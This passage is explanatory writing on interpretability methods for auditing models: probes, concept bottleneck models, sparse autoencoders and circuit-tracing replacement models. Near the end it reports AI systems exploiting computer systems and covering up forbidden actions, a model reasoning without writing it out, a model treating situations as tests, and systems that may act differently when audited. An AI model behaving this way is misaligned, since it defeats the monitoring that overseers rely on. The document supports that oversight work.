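A developer could use such a probe in place of the model's verdicts, much as psychologists replaced judges with models of their judgments. With 3,349 human labels, a probe of one 24-billion-parameter model was right 75.3 percent of the time on new cases, compared with 70.0 percent for the model's own verdicts. Unlike judgmental bootstrapping, this method needs a record of the right answers.

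### Decisions that pass through named concepts

An analyst fits a probe to a network that already exists. A developer can instead build a network whose decisions depend on readable properties. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. These models first predict named concepts from the input, then predict the answer from the concepts alone:

answer = g(c(x))

For a photograph of a bird, the concepts c(x) might include wing colour and beak shape, and g might be a weighted sum. If the model gets the wing colour wrong, a user can correct it and see whether the answer changes. The concepts in principle account for the whole answer, leaving no residual, but a score such as 0.73 for "grey wings" can carry other information about the photograph, a problem researchers call leakage.

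Relying only on concepts can make a model less accurate. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, compared several designs on a dataset of 200 bird species. An ordinary network was right 88 percent of the time and a concept bottleneck model 65 percent. A version that learned its concepts from the trained network's activations reached 76 percent. Adding a residual channel, which also reads the activations h, raised this to 85 percent:

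answer = g(c) + r(h)

This looks like the auditor's equation J = s + e, but here the system computes its answer by adding the two parts. The residual channel r can still depend on the same concepts as the readable part g. If a bank built its scoring system this way, g might give a sensible weight to income while r lowered the scores of people with low incomes even further. An auditor would have to examine both parts before saying how much income mattered.

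Ghosh and colleagues' own method, Route, Interpret, Repeat, passes whole cases to the residual instead of adding a correction to every case. It works as follows:

1. Start with a trained network and a set of concepts that can be predicted from its activations.
2. Train a readable model, which they call an expert, together with a selector that decides which cases the expert should handle. The expert learns to match the network's outputs on those cases, and the selector must give it at least a set share of them.
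3. Subtract the expert's outputs from the network's. Retrain the network's last few layers to approximate the difference, concentrating on cases that no expert has taken.
4. Treat the result as a new black box and go back to step 2. Stop when the experts cover at least 90 percent of cases or the residual's accuracy falls below 70 percent.

Step 2 weights each case by the probability that it reaches the current expert. Suppose the first two selectors give a case probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, and the third gives it 0.9. Its weight in training the third expert is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36. After training, a case goes to the first expert whose selector gives it a probability of at least 0.5. The experts express their decisions as logical rules about concepts.

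Ghosh and colleagues tested the method on seven combinations of network and dataset. The scores below are accuracy for images of birds and other animals, and AUC for medical images.

| Task | Experts | Cases covered | Original network | Experts only | Experts and residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, first network | 6 | 90% | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Birds, second network | 6 | 95% | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
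| Animals, first network | 4 | 91% | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Animals, second network | 6 | 94% | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 6 | 90% | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Skin lesions (SIIM-ISIC) | 6 | 94% | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 3 | 98% | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

The 90 percent coverage is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers kept adding experts until they reached it. The scores measure agreement with the correct labels rather than with the original network, so they don't show how faithfully the experts reproduce it. The more informative result is that the experts lost little accuracy while relying only on named concepts.

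The leftover cases were hard. Judging from the figures, the residual for the first bird network was right about two thirds of the time. The original network also did badly on such cases, so a bank using this method might reasonably send them to a loan officer.

The cases that the experts explain can still contain a serious fault. Ghosh and colleagues trained a network to separate waterbirds from landbirds, using pictures in which the background usually indicated the answer. The network correctly classified 96 percent of waterbirds on water but only 67 percent of those on land. The experts' rules included the background as a concept, which exposed the problem. After the researchers removed background information from the network and extracted new experts, accuracy was between 89 and 91 percent for both groups. They caution that the concepts in such rules may not causally affect the network's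 answers.

### Sparse autoencoders and what they miss

Concept models need a list of concepts, just as a surrogate needs a list of cues. A sparse autoencoder finds its own. It rewrites a network's activations x as a sum of a few features from a very large set, plus an error:

x = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ + e(x)

Each feature has a fixed direction dᵢ and a strength aᵢ, which is zero for most features on any given input. Training reduces the squared error while limiting the number of active features, so it trades fidelity against size, as fitting a global surrogate does. Researchers then interpret each feature by reading the texts that activate it. The same activations always give the same error, so the error is systematic.

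A small reconstruction error can still make a model's predictions much worse. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the effect of replacing one layer's activations with reconstructions from the best sparse autoencoders of the time. The language model's predictions usually became about as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

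Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the error had any structure. They collected about 247,000 activation vectors from each language model they studied and fitted a linear regression on 150,000 of them to predict the error e(x) from the original activations x. The regression explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error on the remaining vectors, depending on the autoencoder. A second regression predicted only the size of the error and explained between 70 and 95 percent of its variance.

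No weighted sum of the cues can predict the loan surrogate's residual, because the surrogate was fitted by ordinary regression. A weighted sum of the activations can predict some of a sparse autoencoder's error, because the autoencoder can use only a few features at a time. If the activations are the sum of three features and the autoencoder has learned only two, the error is the third feature, which a weighted sum of the activations can recover. Engels and colleagues take the predictable part of the error as a sign that autoencoders are failing to learn whole groups of directions.

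The rest of the error, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear, is harder to remove. In the middle layers they studied, it stayed roughly constant as autoencoders grew, provided the number of active features didn't change. Suppose a small autoencoder leaves 20 percent of the variance unexplained, and half of that is nonlinear error. A larger one might leave 15 percent unexplained, but nonlinear error would still make up 10 percent of the variance. When the researchers trained new autoencoders on the nonlinear error, these reconstructed it poorly and produced features that were harder to interpret. The nonlinear error also harmed the language model's predictions in proportion to its size.

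Larger autoencoders mostly reconstructed activations poorly on the same words in the same contexts as smaller ones. An auditor can therefore predict where the readable features will describe the activations badly, even though she can't tell what they miss.

Later work has shown that the error depends partly on the training data. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained autoencoders only on clinical text. These autoencoders left a smaller error than general-purpose ones, and less of it was linearly predictable. A bank could similarly train one on loan applications but should still expect some nonlinear error. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, warns that researchers use "dark matter" for several different quantities. It adds that some of the error comes from imperfect fitting, so an error that persists as autoencoders grow doesn't prove that the network contains something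 no set of features could describe.

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations with zero error without learning the right features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for activations that always lie along one direction and vary only in strength. An autoencoder can reproduce them exactly with two features, each at 80 degrees to that direction, whose perpendicular components cancel. A second autoencoder can do the same with two features that tilt along a different perpendicular direction. The cosine similarity between any feature of the first and any feature of the second has an absolute value of only 0.03.

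This is the problem of correlated cues again, and it can mislead an auditor who tests features by removing them. Removing both features from the first autoencoder leaves a squared error equal to the squared size of the original activations. Removing only one leaves a squared error 8.3 times as large, because nothing cancels the remaining feature's sideways part. Real activations vary in many directions, so this is an extreme case, but it shows that a large effect from removing one feature doesn't prove that the network uses that feature on its own.

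### Replacement models and error terms

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network. To follow a computation from the prompt to the answer, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built a "replacement model" in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). In the language models they studied, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each word. They kept the attention and replaced the MLPs with readable features. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

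The researchers trained up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. With the largest set, the small model's replacement gave the same most likely next word or word-part as the original on 50 percent of prompts. The researchers used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence, so the sample was not random and excluded the easiest prompts. Modest errors in each layer can build up and change the final answer.

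To explain a single prompt, the researchers make the match exact. They record the original model's activations, hold its attention patterns fixed, and add an error term wherever the features fall short:

MLP output = sum of the features' contributions + error

By construction, the corrected version reproduces every activation and the final output on that prompt, just as s + e reproduces J.

The researchers then draw a graph that traces how the words of the prompt and the active features influence the answer. The error terms are nodes that affect other nodes but receive no input, so a reader can't trace them back. For one prompt about a telephone, the researchers could trace 61 percent of the influence on the answer to the words of the prompt. When each feature wrote to only one layer, they could trace 37 percent.

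On unusual prompts, error nodes can make up much of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, and it refused. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what led to the refusal. This seriously limits auditors, who often most want to understand the unusual cases.

Some gaps don't appear in the error terms. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph didn't show how it had picked out 1945, because that step depended on attention. People can also misinterpret a feature, which leaves no numerical error. The researchers at first took one feature to mean that a sum ended in 5, when it responded to adding numbers that ended in 6 and 9.

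Features that reproduce the original model's output may still work differently from it, which is Hoffman's paramorphic problem inside the network. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing activations in the corrected version and in the original model and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged considerably over further layers. Their graphs did better at predicting which features would affect each other, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between the predicted influence and the measured effect of removing a feature. The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses, which researchers still have to test on the original model.

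### Comparing them with output surrogates

| Method | Access | Cost | Coverage | How to test for cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output surrogate | Scores and cues, or permission to submit cases | Thousands of cases and a regression | All sampled cases, for the listed cues | Edit the form and resubmit it |
| Probe | Activations and labelled cases | One regression per property | One property at a time | Remove the property from the activations |
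| Concept model with a residual | The network or its training data, and concept labels | Training new parts of the system | 90 to 98 percent of cases in Ghosh and colleagues' tests | Change the value of a concept |
| Sparse autoencoder | A large collection of activations | Training a large set of features and labelling them | One point in the network, with an error | Remove or strengthen a feature |
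| Replacement model | The whole network | Training millions of features, then studying each graph | One prompt at a time, without the formation of attention patterns | Change features in the original network |

Whether an auditor can use these methods will often depend on access. An outside auditor may be able to submit forms to a bank's system but not to record its activations. For open models, *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) provides free software that produces graphs like Ameisen and colleagues' and lets users intervene on the features. Its developers tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Somebody still has to train the features first and interpret each graph afterwards.

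A surrogate can describe how missed payments affect the model's judgments of thousands of applicants, while a graph describes how the model processed one applicant's form. For a suspected cue such as the postcode, editing the form is the easiest test, and access to the network's internals may add little. In Liu and Yang's simulations, GPT-6 Astra found the planted fault just as reliably without seeing the network's weights.

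Looking inside the network is more valuable when nobody knows which input to change, or when the system might behave differently because it detects an audit. Resubmitting forms with changed inputs would not reveal the second problem if the system treated every resubmission as a test.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into readable components. Over the past year, the team has turned instead to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

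Several of Lindsey's reasons for the change are urgent safety problems. AI systems have exploited real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this. Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and argues that this makes monitors that inspect activations directly more urgent.

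The decision is some evidence that complete explanations of large models aren't close, since researchers with full access to the models and years of experience with these methods chose to put their effort elsewhere. But urgent safety work could justify the change even if research on complete explanations were going well, and the decision is only weak evidence about whether such explanations are possible in the long run. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

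Other researchers remain optimistic about understanding whole networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts in the same neurons. In newer image models, Cammarata finds 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. If the same is true of language models, researchers could study neurons directly and avoid the errors that sparse autoencoders introduce. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and even if it is right, an auditor would have to explain how thousands of readable neurons combine to produce a loan score.

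Researchers at Anthropic have also tried translating activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe activations and another to reconstruct them from the description. The difference between the original and the reconstruction is again a residual. During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so in its output.

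Training rewards these descriptions for how well the activations can be reconstructed from them, not for being true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. If a description of the activations on Applicant E's form mentioned the postcode, the loan auditor would also have to change the postcode on the form to confirm that it affects the decision.
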